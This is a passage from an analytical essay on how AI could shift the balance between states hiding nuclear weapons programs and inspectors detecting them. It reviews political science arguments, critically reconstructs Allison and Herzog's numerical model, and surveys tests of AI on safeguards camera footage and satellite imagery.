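Correlation between channels is the biggest limit on what searchers gain by adding more. If the ten new channels only repeat the old ones, as when a second company photographs the same roof, the chance of detection stays at 40 percent. If five of the ten are independent, it reaches 54 percent. Using the same AI model to read all twenty channels is a less obvious danger, because whatever misleads it in one may mislead it in the others. The hider has the same problem if one model writes all the false documents, because analysts who learn to recognise patterns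 in its writing could expose them together.

The last row of the table matters because one leak is rarely enough in practice. Watching more channels also produces more false alarms. If each channel has a 1 percent chance of wrongly implicating an innocent site, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 percent with ten channels and 18 percent with twenty. Sensible inspectors therefore want a second piece of evidence. Under that rule, AI used only by the hider cuts the chance of exposure by about two-thirds, from 26 to 9 percent. The leak argument is much weaker if governments demand corroboration, as they have had good reason to do since 2003.

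### Whether states can put AI to use in a weapons program

The arguments so far assume that a state can use AI well. Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, doubts that this is easy. He distinguishes three stages of adopting a technology (getting access to it, putting it into regular use and fitting it into an existing program) and argues that weapons programs often fail at the later stages. They may lack the tacit knowledge, industry or competent management that the technology requires. Other governments also respond with export controls, better monitoring and sabotage.

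His main evidence is the Khan network, which looks like the easiest case for the spread of weapons technology. Khan's plans were incomplete, inaccurate and based on a design that its European developer had abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed their own simpler designs took two years on average. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure and the trained people. Because his customers all used the same parts, the parts became a warning sign, and intelligence agencies followed those bound for Libya from the factory to the ship. Montgomery concludes that the network slowed proliferation overall. He expects the net effect of AI to be small too, as each side adapts to the other.

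Allison and Herzog reply that AI is unlike centrifuges. Companies train general-purpose models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those skills, some of which are also useful in weapons work. Ordinary businesses already use the models, so a government can recruit people who know how to work with them. Allison and Herzog compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations. The European Leadership Network (2024), a security think tank, also stresses that AI is intangible and spreads easily.

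This reply is persuasive about access and everyday use. It is less persuasive about the rest, since good advice from a model doesn't stop rival directors from withholding results from each other or supply a missing machine-tool industry. But the reply weakens the other half of Montgomery's case. Khan's customers revealed their programs by importing unusual parts, whereas a state can obtain a language model without a shipment that could be searched. To act on AI advice, the state would still eventually have to make purchases and construct buildings, which remain visible.

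Searchers also have to learn to use AI, and inspectorates are slow to adopt new tools. Allison and Herzog think this gives the hider an advantage, and they include that advantage in their numerical model.

### Why better monitoring can cost inspectors access

Some of the best channels exist only because a state lets inspectors in, and its willingness to do so may depend on what inspectors can learn with their tools. The channel calculation overlooked this by assuming that searchers could add channels by working harder.

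Vaynman explains this with the transparency-security trade-off, an idea she developed with Andrew Coe. Rivals in an arms control agreement need enough transparency to catch each other cheating, but the same transparency can show each side where the other is vulnerable. If it would reveal too much, both may prefer no agreement, even when both would gain from limiting their arms.

The problem predates AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the test ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, partly because inspectors could also spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

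Vaynman's framework looks at how a new technology affects three things:

- **Unilateral monitoring** is what a state can observe without the other side's consent, mostly with satellites. Improvements here make agreements easier, because the watched state gives up nothing that it wasn't already losing.
- **Demonstrable control** is the ability to limit what a monitor collects and to prove to the watched state that the limit holds. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution scores well. A human inspector scores worse, since the host can choose the route but can't stop the visitor looking around, or check what the visitor remembers afterwards.
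- **Concealment** is the ability to hide things. Better hiding of violations makes agreements harder, because the other side demands more access. Better hiding of legitimate secrets makes them easier, because inspections then cost less.

AI mostly helps with unilateral monitoring, since software can go through far more satellite images, though its strange and unpredictable errors limit how much anyone can rely on it. Vaynman thinks it does badly on demonstrable control, because governments treat their algorithms as secrets and even the designers often can't explain how a neural network reaches its answers. AI also makes it harder for a state to judge which facts it has to protect, because it can't know what a rival's software might infer by combining a minor fact with thousands of others. On concealment, she expects AI to help a state hide violations more than it helps protect legitimate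 secrets. Overall, she thinks AI makes agreements less likely, except those that states can check entirely from outside.

Daley describes a feedback loop in a hypothetical deal between the United States and China to monitor large AI training runs, and the same loop could apply to weapons inspections. As analysis improves, the inspected state hands over less data because it fears what the data will reveal. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases that fear. Stored data makes the loop harder to escape, because the state also has to worry about what future software will extract from records it hands over today.

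Suppose that eight of the twenty channels in the invented example depend on the state's consent. If the state withdraws it, the chance of exposure falls from 64 to 46 percent, leaving the searchers worse off than they were without AI. This probably understates the loss, because physical sampling by inspectors caught North Korea within months. Refusals would also become harder to interpret. At present, rejecting the Additional Protocol invites some suspicion. If many innocent states had a plausible fear of AI-assisted spying, a guilty one could use the same excuse.

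It is uncertain how much this applies to the IAEA. Vaynman is mainly concerned with rival militaries inspecting each other, whereas IAEA inspectors work for an international body that must keep what it learns confidential. Many states have accepted its inspections for decades. The fear would grow if they thought that the agency's software, or its supplier, was passing information to a rival. Vaynman suggests that states could develop a narrow AI tool together from the start, so that each side understands what it can do. American and Soviet scientists cooperated on verification in this way during the Cold War.

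### Telling civilian work from military work

The severity of the trade-off also depends on the technology being inspected. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access reveals more information unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

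Nuclear technology has the first problem, as enrichment plants show, but not the second. Nuclear plants are separate from most other industry, so an inspector who visits one learns little about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states accepted such intrusive inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, and West Germany later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

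Biotechnology is hard to inspect because a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and an inspection may expose trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. Vaynman and Volpe class it with cyber weapons and drones, where attempts at arms control have mostly failed. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as a partial exception, because states signed it but couldn't agree on how to verify it. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. They have few military uses, but the civilian industry is enormous, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their processes.

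AI could therefore affect the three kinds of weapon quite differently. For nuclear programs, physical traces and legal access both favour detection, and the main risk is that states become less willing to give access. For biological programs, outsiders may have to judge a laboratory's purpose largely from its documents, staff and purchases, so an AI-written cover story is most useful there.

### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

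The arguments so far start with a state that has decided to hide a program, but hiding is one of four routes to a bomb that MIT political scientist Vipin Narang describes in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017). A sprinter builds weapons openly and as fast as it can. A hider works in secret. A state in sheltered pursuit relies on a powerful ally to protect its program, as Israel did with the United States. A hedger develops the technology to build a weapon later, without having decided to build one.

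According to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, Narang counts at least 29 countries that have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 that specifically tried to build them and 10 that succeeded. Most countries that hid their programs were caught. The exception is South Africa, which built its weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them and told the world in 1993. American officials had suspected a program but had little concrete information, partly because they watched the Southern Hemisphere less closely. Better satellite coverage and software to sort the images would help with that gap. South Africa could also hide its program more easily because it joined the NPT only in 1991, and so had not accepted the full inspections that members must.

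Allison and Herzog argue that the odds of detection affect which route a state takes. Hedging inside a legal civilian program is safer when the odds are high, and hiding becomes more attractive as they fall. A state that is already hiding and fears exposure may abandon the program or sprint for a weapon. Better detection could therefore prompt a state to speed up a hidden program, which is bad if other governments aren't ready to respond.

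Deterrence complicates the comparison between p0 and p1, the chances of timely detection without and with AI. If better detection deters the states least able to hide a program, the few that still try will be the most capable. The share of hidden programs that searchers find could then fall even though fewer states are building bombs. A government that wrongly thinks AI makes hiding easy may also start a program it would otherwise have avoided, and then get caught.

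Narang expects hedgers and hiders to be the most common types in the coming decades. Hedgers are hard to detect because their plants are mostly legal and declared, so there may be no secret site to find. Other governments need to detect the decision to build a weapon and the fairly short period of work that follows. AI might help an intelligence agency notice signs of that decision sooner. If it also shortened the work, governments could learn of the decision promptly and still have too little time to respond.

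## A numerical model of the race between hiding and finding

Many of the arguments on both sides depend on whether hiders or searchers will improve faster. Allison and Herzog turned that question into a numerical model of nuclear programs, published in *Risk Analysis* in September 2025. The journal's editors and the Society for Risk Analysis gave the article a best-paper award that December, as Herzog reported in *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award* (2025). There seems to be no published reply or correction yet, although the model is simple enough to check by hand.

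Allison and Herzog say that the model's purpose is "not to predict the future, but to impose analytical discipline". They also offer a browser version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), in which readers can change the main settings. There they describe the model as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast".

### Two scores and the gap between them

The model gives each side a score. P(t) is a proliferating state's ability to evade detection in year t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI:

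RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

A positive index favours the hider. Year 0 is 2025, when P is 20 and D is 50, so the index starts at −30. Allison and Herzog chose these unitless scores to reflect what they describe as a consensus that searchers are well ahead today, and they say that only the gap and how it changes matter.

P follows an S-curve. It grows almost exponentially at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling of 120:

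P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the yearly growth rate. The ceiling stands for physical limits that better software can't remove, such as the amount of material a plant has to process.

D rises in steps instead, gaining 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7 and ending the decade at 59. Allison and Herzog compare these steps to two past improvements, swabbing surfaces for nuclear traces and routinely using sharp satellite images.

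A third formula converts the gap into a chance that a secret program is detected:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.10 means that there is always at least a 10 percent chance that something reveals the program, however far ahead the hider gets. The formula is very steep around zero. The chance of detection is 98 percent if the searchers lead by 10 points, 55 percent if the two sides are level, and 12 percent if the hider leads by 10. The chance of detection therefore depends almost entirely on when P passes D, and the size of the lead before or after that hardly matters.

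Allison and Herzog set the steepness to match the IAEA's target of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions of nuclear material. This is weak support because the target is a planning figure, not a measured success rate. An advisory group proposed it in 1977 for planning inspections. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group called its numbers provisional guidelines, not requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such. The target also concerns the diversion of material, not the harder search for secret plants. The formula gives 90 percent only when the searchers lead by about 5 points. At the starting lead of 30, it makes detection practically certain.

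The formula also doesn't distinguish timely detection from late detection. It scores each attempt once, in the year the attempt begins, and doesn't include how long the program stayed hidden. An Iranian-style program discovered after 17 years could therefore count as a detection.

### How often states try

In the model, the number of undetected programs also depends on how often states start them. Allison and Herzog use a rate of 0.05 a year, or one attempt every twenty years worldwide, and give three reasons for it.

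Their clearest reason is that about ten technically advanced NPT members know the full process of making nuclear fuel but have not built weapons. If each has a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret program, the expected total is 0.05 new programs a year.

They then compare this with history. They count four secret efforts that the world uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, or roughly 0.11 a year. Removing Iraq's and North Korea's programs, which began before 1991, gives 0.06, close to their assumption.

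The third reason is that 0.05 "reproduces" the IAEA's 90 percent detection figure. It is hard to see how, because how often states make an attempt can't be inferred from the chance of catching one.

The historical check is weaker than it looks. Iran's unreported centrifuge work went back to 1985, so the same rule would remove Iran too, leaving only Syria and a rate of 0.03 a year. On the other hand, the list omits Libya, which was buying centrifuge parts from the Khan network until 2003. These counts also include only programs that somebody found, whereas the model is meant to count the ones that nobody finds. Even if two in 34 years is the right count, a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from less than 0.01 to about 0.21 a year.

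The model's basic results are proportional to this rate. At 0.03 a year they would be 40 percent lower, and at 0.11 they would more than double. The order of the scenarios would stay the same, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than any single figure.

### Rebuilding the results by hand

Allison and Herzog run the model at three speeds of growth in P.

- **Limited AI** has P doubling about every 36 months. They take this from the spread of tools such as 3D printing between 2000 and 2020, and assume that AI models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student.
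- **Disruptive AI** uses 25 months. This is close to the two-year doubling of transistor counts known as Moore's Law, and it is also the time between the releases of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025.
- **Transformative AI** uses 7 months, a pace at which they say some AI capabilities are already doubling. AI systems help to build better ones, and P gets close to its ceiling by year 3.

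The main result, R(10), is the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, and it can be worked out by hand. Attempts begin at a rate of 0.05 a year. While D is clearly ahead, searchers catch almost all of them. Once P is clearly ahead, searchers catch only the 10 percent that the floor guarantees, so undetected attempts build up at 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. The total is therefore about 0.045 times the number of years left in the decade after P passes D.

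In the slowest scenario g is 0.23, and D stands at 55 from year 3 to year 7. P reaches 55 when

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

which gives e^(−0.23t) = 0.236 and t = 6.3 years. That leaves 3.7 years of the decade, and 3.7 × 0.045 is 0.17. The other two work the same way.

| Scenario | Growth rate g | P passes D after | Years left × 0.045 | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.17 |
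| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | 4.4 years | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These are expected numbers, not probabilities. An expected number of 0.17 corresponds to a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade, and 0.40 to a 33 percent chance. The expected total, detected or not, is only half an attempt per decade, so the 0.40 in the fastest scenario means that about four-fifths of attempts go undetected. Even if P grew infinitely fast, the expected number of undetected attempts would rise only to 0.45.

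Equation 2 almost certainly has a misprinted sign, which matters to anyone rebuilding the model but doesn't affect the paper's conclusions. The detection formula appears without the floor in Equation 2 and with it in Equation 5. Equation 2 has a minus sign in the exponent that Equation 5 lacks, so it makes detection more likely the further the hider pulls ahead. It would give about 0.32, 0.22 and 0.05 for the three scenarios, making the one where AI improves least the most dangerous. Equation 5 gives 0.16, 0.25 and 0.40, which match the published results to within 0.01.

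### Bigger investments in detection, and states that see an opening

Allison and Herzog then ask how much a large, early investment in detection would help. In this "moonshot", D rises by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 in each of years 3 and 6, reaching 82. They have in mind AI-assisted monitoring, satellites that sense heat and new particle detectors. They also make the detection formula steeper, to represent a better ability to combine data from different sensors.

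They add one more complication, which they call opportunism. If hiding becomes easy, more states may try it. The attempt rate then depends on the gap:

attempts per year = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))]

The rate stays near 0.05 while the searchers lead, reaches 0.125 when the hider is 40 points ahead, and approaches 0.20 as that lead grows. Allison and Herzog think of this as two or three extra states deciding to start secret programs.

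| Undetected attempts expected in ten years | Basic model | With the detection moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The moonshot works in the slowest scenario because P stays below D through year 10, when P is about 80 and D is 82. In the middle scenario it postpones the crossing to about year 7.2. In the fastest, the upgrade in year 1 delays the crossing by only four months, from year 1.07 to year 1.41. P is already above 100 by the time the other upgrades arrive, so they can't restore D's lead.

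The steeper formula also makes detection more likely while the searchers lead but less likely once they trail, so the investment in better sensors slightly hurts them when they most need help.

The most alarming figure in the paper is 1.44, which corresponds to a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected program. It can be reproduced by hand. In the fastest scenario, P passes D in year 1.07 and leads by 40 points in year 2.28. Counting 0.045 a year between those dates and four times as much, 0.18, for the remaining 7.7 years gives 1.44. This assumes that the attempt rate jumps to its maximum when the lead reaches 40. The printed formula raises the rate gradually, which gives about 1.34. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the fourfold increase, for which nobody has evidence. Allison and Herzog say that these settings rest on plausibility rather than precedent. They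 also say that they deliberately simplified the model by leaving out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics.

The opportunism formula also assumes that governments know the gap, but they can't see either score and may misjudge how much AI helps.

Allison and Herzog conclude from these results that the best policy depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves moderately, they think early investment in detection can contain the danger, so they propose an initiative in which governments, inspectorates and technology companies would develop detection tools together. If it improves very fast, they expect more from limiting the technology itself, for example through export controls or restrictions on the files that contain a trained model, and from giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

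### Which settings matter

Allison and Herzog tested their results by changing six settings one at a time. The order of the three scenarios never changed. The opportunism boost mattered most, and raising it from 1 to 5 (the baseline is 3) more than doubled the expected number of undetected attempts. They say this holds at all three growth speeds, which seems inconsistent with their finding that opportunism plays no role in the slowest scenario.

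They are also inconsistent about the 10 percent floor. In the main text they say that raising it to 15 percent halves the result in the fastest scenarios. By their own formula, the share of attempts that escape would fall only from 90 to 85 percent, which cuts the result by about 6 percent. In the appendix they report, consistent with the formula, that lowering the floor from 25 to 5 percent raises the result by about a quarter. They recommend raising the floor, for example through wider environmental sampling, as one of the two most valuable things governments could do, but its effect in the model is modest.

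They also say that the results are stable if the starting gap is 20 percent narrower or wider. This is true of the fastest scenario, but the slowest is much more sensitive because P passes D late and each year of delay matters. If P starts at 26 instead of 20, the result rises from about 0.17 to 0.23, and if P starts at 14, the result falls to about 0.06. Since nobody can measure the starting scores, the slow scenario could be several times more or less dangerous than the table shows.

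Of these tests, only the moonshot varies how fast detection improves. This is a serious gap, because the conclusions depend on that assumption more than on any other.

### Why Allison and Herzog expect detection to lag

Even in the slowest scenario, P rises from 20 to 80 over ten years, while D rises from 50 to 59. Allison and Herzog defend this difference mainly with history. They think detection jumps only after a shock, as it did after the Iraqi and Khan revelations. Their oldest example is CORONA, the first American spy satellites, which grew out of Cold War fears.

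They also argue that commercial demand drives general-purpose AI forward, while only a handful of governments pay for detection tools. Developers have to design these tools for one purpose, and a promising algorithm may sit unused for years while an inspectorate validates it or member states worry about their sovereignty.

Some evidence supports this. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* reports that NPT members once again sidelined the use of new technology for detection at a 2025 meeting to prepare their next review conference, despite promising work on AI-assisted monitoring.

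But an undated IAEA brochure describes a major modernisation of the agency's laboratories and computer systems, and says that the number of states with an Additional Protocol rose by about a third in ten years, to 136. Neither sounds like a jump after a crisis. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as a dividing line in the history of safeguards, but they also list two later stages, one in which the IAEA combined its old and new inspection powers into a single system and one in which it began to plan its work around each state as a whole. These look more like a long effort to put the lessons of Iraq into practice than new bursts. So crises may start reforms, but improvement seems to continue between them.

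The steps themselves barely affect the model's results. If D instead climbs smoothly from 50 to 59 over the decade, the three results are 0.16, 0.26 and 0.40, almost exactly as before. The small total gain of 9 points drives the results, and the history of crises doesn't show that the gain has to be so small.

The argument about incentives is also less one-sided than it appears, because inspectors and intelligence agencies can buy commercial models too, and skills such as reading documents in many languages are at least as useful for finding a program as for hiding one. Allison and Herzog consider it plausible that AI will greatly improve surveillance, but their closest simulation of this is the moonshot, where detection still improves in three fixed steps however fast AI advances.

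### What the growth rates measure

P is supposed to measure how well a state can hide, but its growth rates come from general technologies such as 3D printing, computer chips and AI models. The model treats progress in these technologies as equal progress in concealment. Better tools for building a centrifuge may help a state hide one indirectly, by making the program smaller or faster, but they don't necessarily do so.

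The seven-month figure shows how large this leap is. It matches a finding in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation group METR. The study tested 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completed half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months. The researchers warned that it depends on the kind of task tested, and their tasks were all in software and didn't include hiding buildings from satellites.

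The trend may have sped up since. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong forum post, estimates a much faster recent pace from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more long tasks, though METR notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and disputes how the trend should be read. In the nuclear model, if P grew tenfold a year before nearing its ceiling, it would pass D after about seven months instead of thirteen, but the result would rise only from 0.40 to 0.43.

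If P tracked software ability, the fastest scenario would put the crossing in 2026 or early 2027, so hiding a nuclear program should by now be about as easy as finding one. Nobody has shown that it is. Bajema and Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, concluded from a year-long study that the effect of AI on weapons of mass destruction "does not yet constitute a revolution". They were not responding to the model, and they would have had no evidence of undetected programs. Still, their judgement fits the view that AI's progress with software has not carried over to weapons work at the same rate.

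### If both sides improve at the same speed

The simplest way to test the assumption of unequal growth is to remove it. Suppose that D follows the same S-curve as P, with the same growth rate and the same ceiling, but starts from 50:

D(t) = 120 / (1 + 1.4e^(−gt))

P then does not overtake D at any speed, because the 5 in P's formula is larger than the 1.4 in D's. Compared with the basic model, the expected number of undetected attempts falls from 0.17 to 0.00 in the slowest scenario, from 0.26 to 0.00 in the middle one and from 0.40 to about 0.13 in the fastest.

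The remaining 0.13 comes from the shared ceiling. In the fastest scenario both scores are close to 120 by year 5, and the detection formula sets searchers' chance of success at 55 percent when the scores are equal. Undetected attempts then accrue at 0.0225 a year, about half the usual rate. There is no strong reason for the two ceilings to be equal, since one represents limits on hiding a plant and the other limits on detecting it. If the detection ceiling were 130 instead of 120, the result would drop below 0.01.

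Equal growth is also an assumption, and probably a generous one, because inspectorates adopt new tools slowly. In an intermediate case, D follows its S-curve at half the growth rate of P in the fastest scenario. P then overtakes D after about 2.1 years, the gap later closes as both approach the ceiling, and the expected number of undetected attempts is about 0.28. This is roughly double the number under equal growth but well below the published 0.40.

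In the basic scenarios, the hider benefits from AI while the searchers keep improving at about their old pace. The results are therefore closer to pH, the chance of detection when only the hider has AI, than to p1, the chance when both sides do. They show convincingly that a hider who improves much faster than the searchers will overtake them within a decade, even from a long way behind, and that a late response helps little. But Allison and Herzog assumed that hiders would improve faster, so the results are not evidence that they will. Their warning that very fast AI progress would make investment in detection nearly useless depends on the same assumption. It holds if detection can improve only in a few fixed steps, but not if searchers can turn AI progress into better detection even half as quickly as hiders turn it into better concealment.

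## Tests of AI as a detection tool

Allison and Herzog had to assume how fast searchers would improve. Other researchers have measured how much AI helps with particular detection tasks, such as reviewing camera footage and searching satellite images. Their results are relevant to pS, the chance of detection when only the searchers have AI, because no opponent in these experiments used AI to evade detection.

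In nearly every test, nobody was trying to defeat the detector by other means either. Researchers need to know the right answers in advance to score a detector, so they use known sites, such as declared power stations or a research reactor whose operators share their logs. High scores on these sites show that AI can save analysts a lot of time, but they are much weaker evidence that it would find a disguised plant.

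### Camera footage from declared plants

The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, leave cameras running in declared plants between visits, and someone has to review the recordings. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, describes inspectors in a Luxembourg review room working through thousands of hours of footage. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories (2021) in the United States say that reviewers have to look for "unknown unknowns" and can tolerate very few misses.

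Inspectors have usually relied on motion detection, which flags changes in the picture and so produces many events of no interest. Early AI experiments trained software to recognise one object, the heavy cask that carries spent reactor fuel. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reported a mean average precision of 92.9 percent on 475 surveillance images. That score combines how many casks the software found, how many it wrongly reported and how accurately it located them, so it is not the percentage of casks found. An IAEA team then trained software to spot casks moving from cooling ponds to dry storage at CANDU plants, a Canadian reactor design. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes the software's accuracy in tests as "far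 superior" to that of motion detection.

Software trained on one plant's casks may not work at another plant, where the objects and camera angles differ. The Next Generation Model Trainer, a tool that inspectorates tested for a study published in May 2026, addresses this by training a separate small model for each camera and each area of interest. According to Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, the tool relies mainly on a large vision model already trained on other images. It adds a simple classifier trained to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a cask is in view. The inspector labels a few well-chosen images, and the software extends those labels to similar ones.

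The Joint Research Centre reports that the tool cut the number of events needing focused manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11 without missing any that mattered. Euratom is now rolling it out. This is the best evidence so far that AI helps inspectors, because it comes from real footage and the inspectors' own work.

The 98 percent figure measures how much the tool discards, but it matters more whether the tool ever discards something important. Eleven events are too few to tell. Even if all 11 were genuine and the tool missed none, the result would be statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 24 percent. Testers would need about 300 genuine events without a miss to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. They could collect that many by pooling data from many cameras.

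The footage also came from declared plants where, as far as anyone knows, nobody was diverting material. The test can therefore show that the tool recognises the ordinary activities inspectors taught it, but not how it would perform against staff trying to make a diversion look like routine maintenance. The training labels cannot include the "unknown unknowns" that Sandia's researchers mention.

A more flexible tool might help with those. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, used multimodal foundation models, which are large models trained on pictures and text together. These models turn images and phrases into lists of numbers, with similar things close together, so a reviewer can search footage by typing a description without first training a classifier. The team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tried its toolkit at a training exercise, on images made to resemble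 safeguards footage. The team processed the images overnight and showed participants the results on the last day. Participants liked searching with text, which is encouraging about usability but doesn't show how many events the toolkit would miss.

The simplest way to use such a model is to ask it whether a clip shows anything unusual. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) uses prompts of this kind for street crime and factory defects, and limits the answer to one word, yes or no. As the title suggests, that answer is a poor substitute for a score, because it sorts clips into two groups without ranking them. An inspector with 700 events to review in one afternoon needs to know which to open first.

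### Satellite images

Cameras watch sites that a state has declared, but searchers must cover far more ground to find undeclared ones. According to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), an announcement of a research seminar, commercial high-resolution satellites image millions of square kilometres a day, while an analyst can review only about 100.

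The clearest measurement of what AI adds to detection dates from 2017 and concerns air defences. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained software on fewer than 100 missile sites in China and ran it over about 88,640 square kilometres in the southeast of the country. The software returned about 2,100 candidate locations, which four people with no experience of analysing images checked in an average of 42 minutes. A traditional search of the same area was almost exactly as accurate but took 81 times as long, or about 57 hours.

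Speed has not been the obstacle since then. The system described in *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) searched 119,000 square kilometres in two hours and detected 3,200 fracking wells. Its detection models found over 90 percent of their targets in tests.

Missile sites and gas wells are easy cases because there are many of them and they look alike from above. Marcum's team kept only missile sites with a recognisable pattern, typically four to six launch pads around a command post. Secret enrichment plants are few and have no common layout.

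The nuclear experiments have mostly avoided this difficulty by using plants that are easy to recognise. For *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Elliott, Shields and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory collected images of 242 reactor sites and trained software to tell them from dams, gas-fired power stations and electrical substations. The software identified reactors correctly 98 percent of the time. But it only had to choose among four labels for a picture that somebody had already selected, which is much easier than finding a reactor in an unsorted landscape. The researchers called for rigorous further testing.

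In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) used images of well-known nuclear complexes to train software to outline buildings, then tested it on images of nuclear sites from other sources. The software found most of the structures they wanted, with some false positives. It would save an analyst time in mapping a complex and noticing a new building, but the analyst has to know about the complex first.

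A study of the Pyongsan uranium mine in North Korea also used AI on a site whose location was already known. North Korea has kept international inspectors out of the mine since 1992. According to Defense One (2021), a Stanford team led by Sulgiye Park worked with the company Orbital Insight to run satellite photographs of the mine through software that classifies land use. The AI helped assess how active the mine was, which is a question that comes after detection.

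Stanford's seminar announcement describes the visual signs of weapons work as subtle, different at every plant and "deliberately obfuscated", and says that no automatic method could tell whether a site was making weapons. Image models have improved a great deal since April 2024, but there are still few examples to train them on. The Stanford experiment relied on analysts and students, who compared heat images with ordinary ones and confirmed that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably now running.

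Researchers could test software against real concealment by giving it old images of sites that were secret at the time, such as Syria's reactor in 2005 or Natanz in 2001. There are only a few such sites, so the result would be imprecise. The training data of a large modern model also probably includes captioned photographs of both places, so the model might recognise them without being able to detect a site that is still secret.

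### Why a good detector returns mostly false alarms

Software that does very well in a laboratory can do badly over a large area, even when the sites are conspicuous. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, continued the work on Chinese missile sites with a better model. In validation, the model recognised 99 percent of the sites and correctly rejected 99.75 percent of the other images. They then ran it over about 90,000 square kilometres of southeast China containing 16 sites. It found all 16 but also flagged 338 places without one, so about 95 percent of its candidates were wrong.

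The errors came from the rarity of missile sites, not from a defect in the software. Missile sites made up a fifth of the images in its validation set but a minute fraction of the real landscape, where it had far more chances to make a mistake. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99 percent accuracy would make about 88,000 errors while searching 10,000 square kilometres.

In a hypothetical search for hidden nuclear plants, five of one million image tiles contain a plant. The detector finds 80 percent of real sites and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other tiles, so it returns 4 real sites and about 1,000 false ones.

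Searchers then apply a second, independent check, perhaps heat images or purchasing records. It passes 90 percent of the real sites and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves about 3.6 real sites and 10 false ones, so about one lead in four is now real.

Working with odds gives the same result. Before the search, the odds that a given tile holds a plant are about 1 to 200,000. A hit from the detector multiplies them by 800, because the detector flags 80 percent of real sites but only 0.1 percent of empty tiles. Passing the second check multiplies them by another 90, which brings them to 0.36 to 1, or a 26 percent chance. A third independent check as good as the second would raise the chance to 97 percent.

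| Assumptions | Real sites left | False alarms left | Share of leads that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Detector and independent second check | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |
| Second check passes 12% of false alarms instead of 1% | 3.6 | 120 | 3% |
| Disguise means the detector finds 20% of sites instead of 80% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| The country has no hidden sites | 0 | 10 | 0% |

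AI greatly reduces the number of image tiles that analysts must review. At one minute per tile, an analyst would need about eight working years to review a million tiles, but 17 hours to review the thousand flagged ones. A search that no agency would have attempted becomes routine, which could matter a great deal in cases like Syria's, where the failure was one of analysis.

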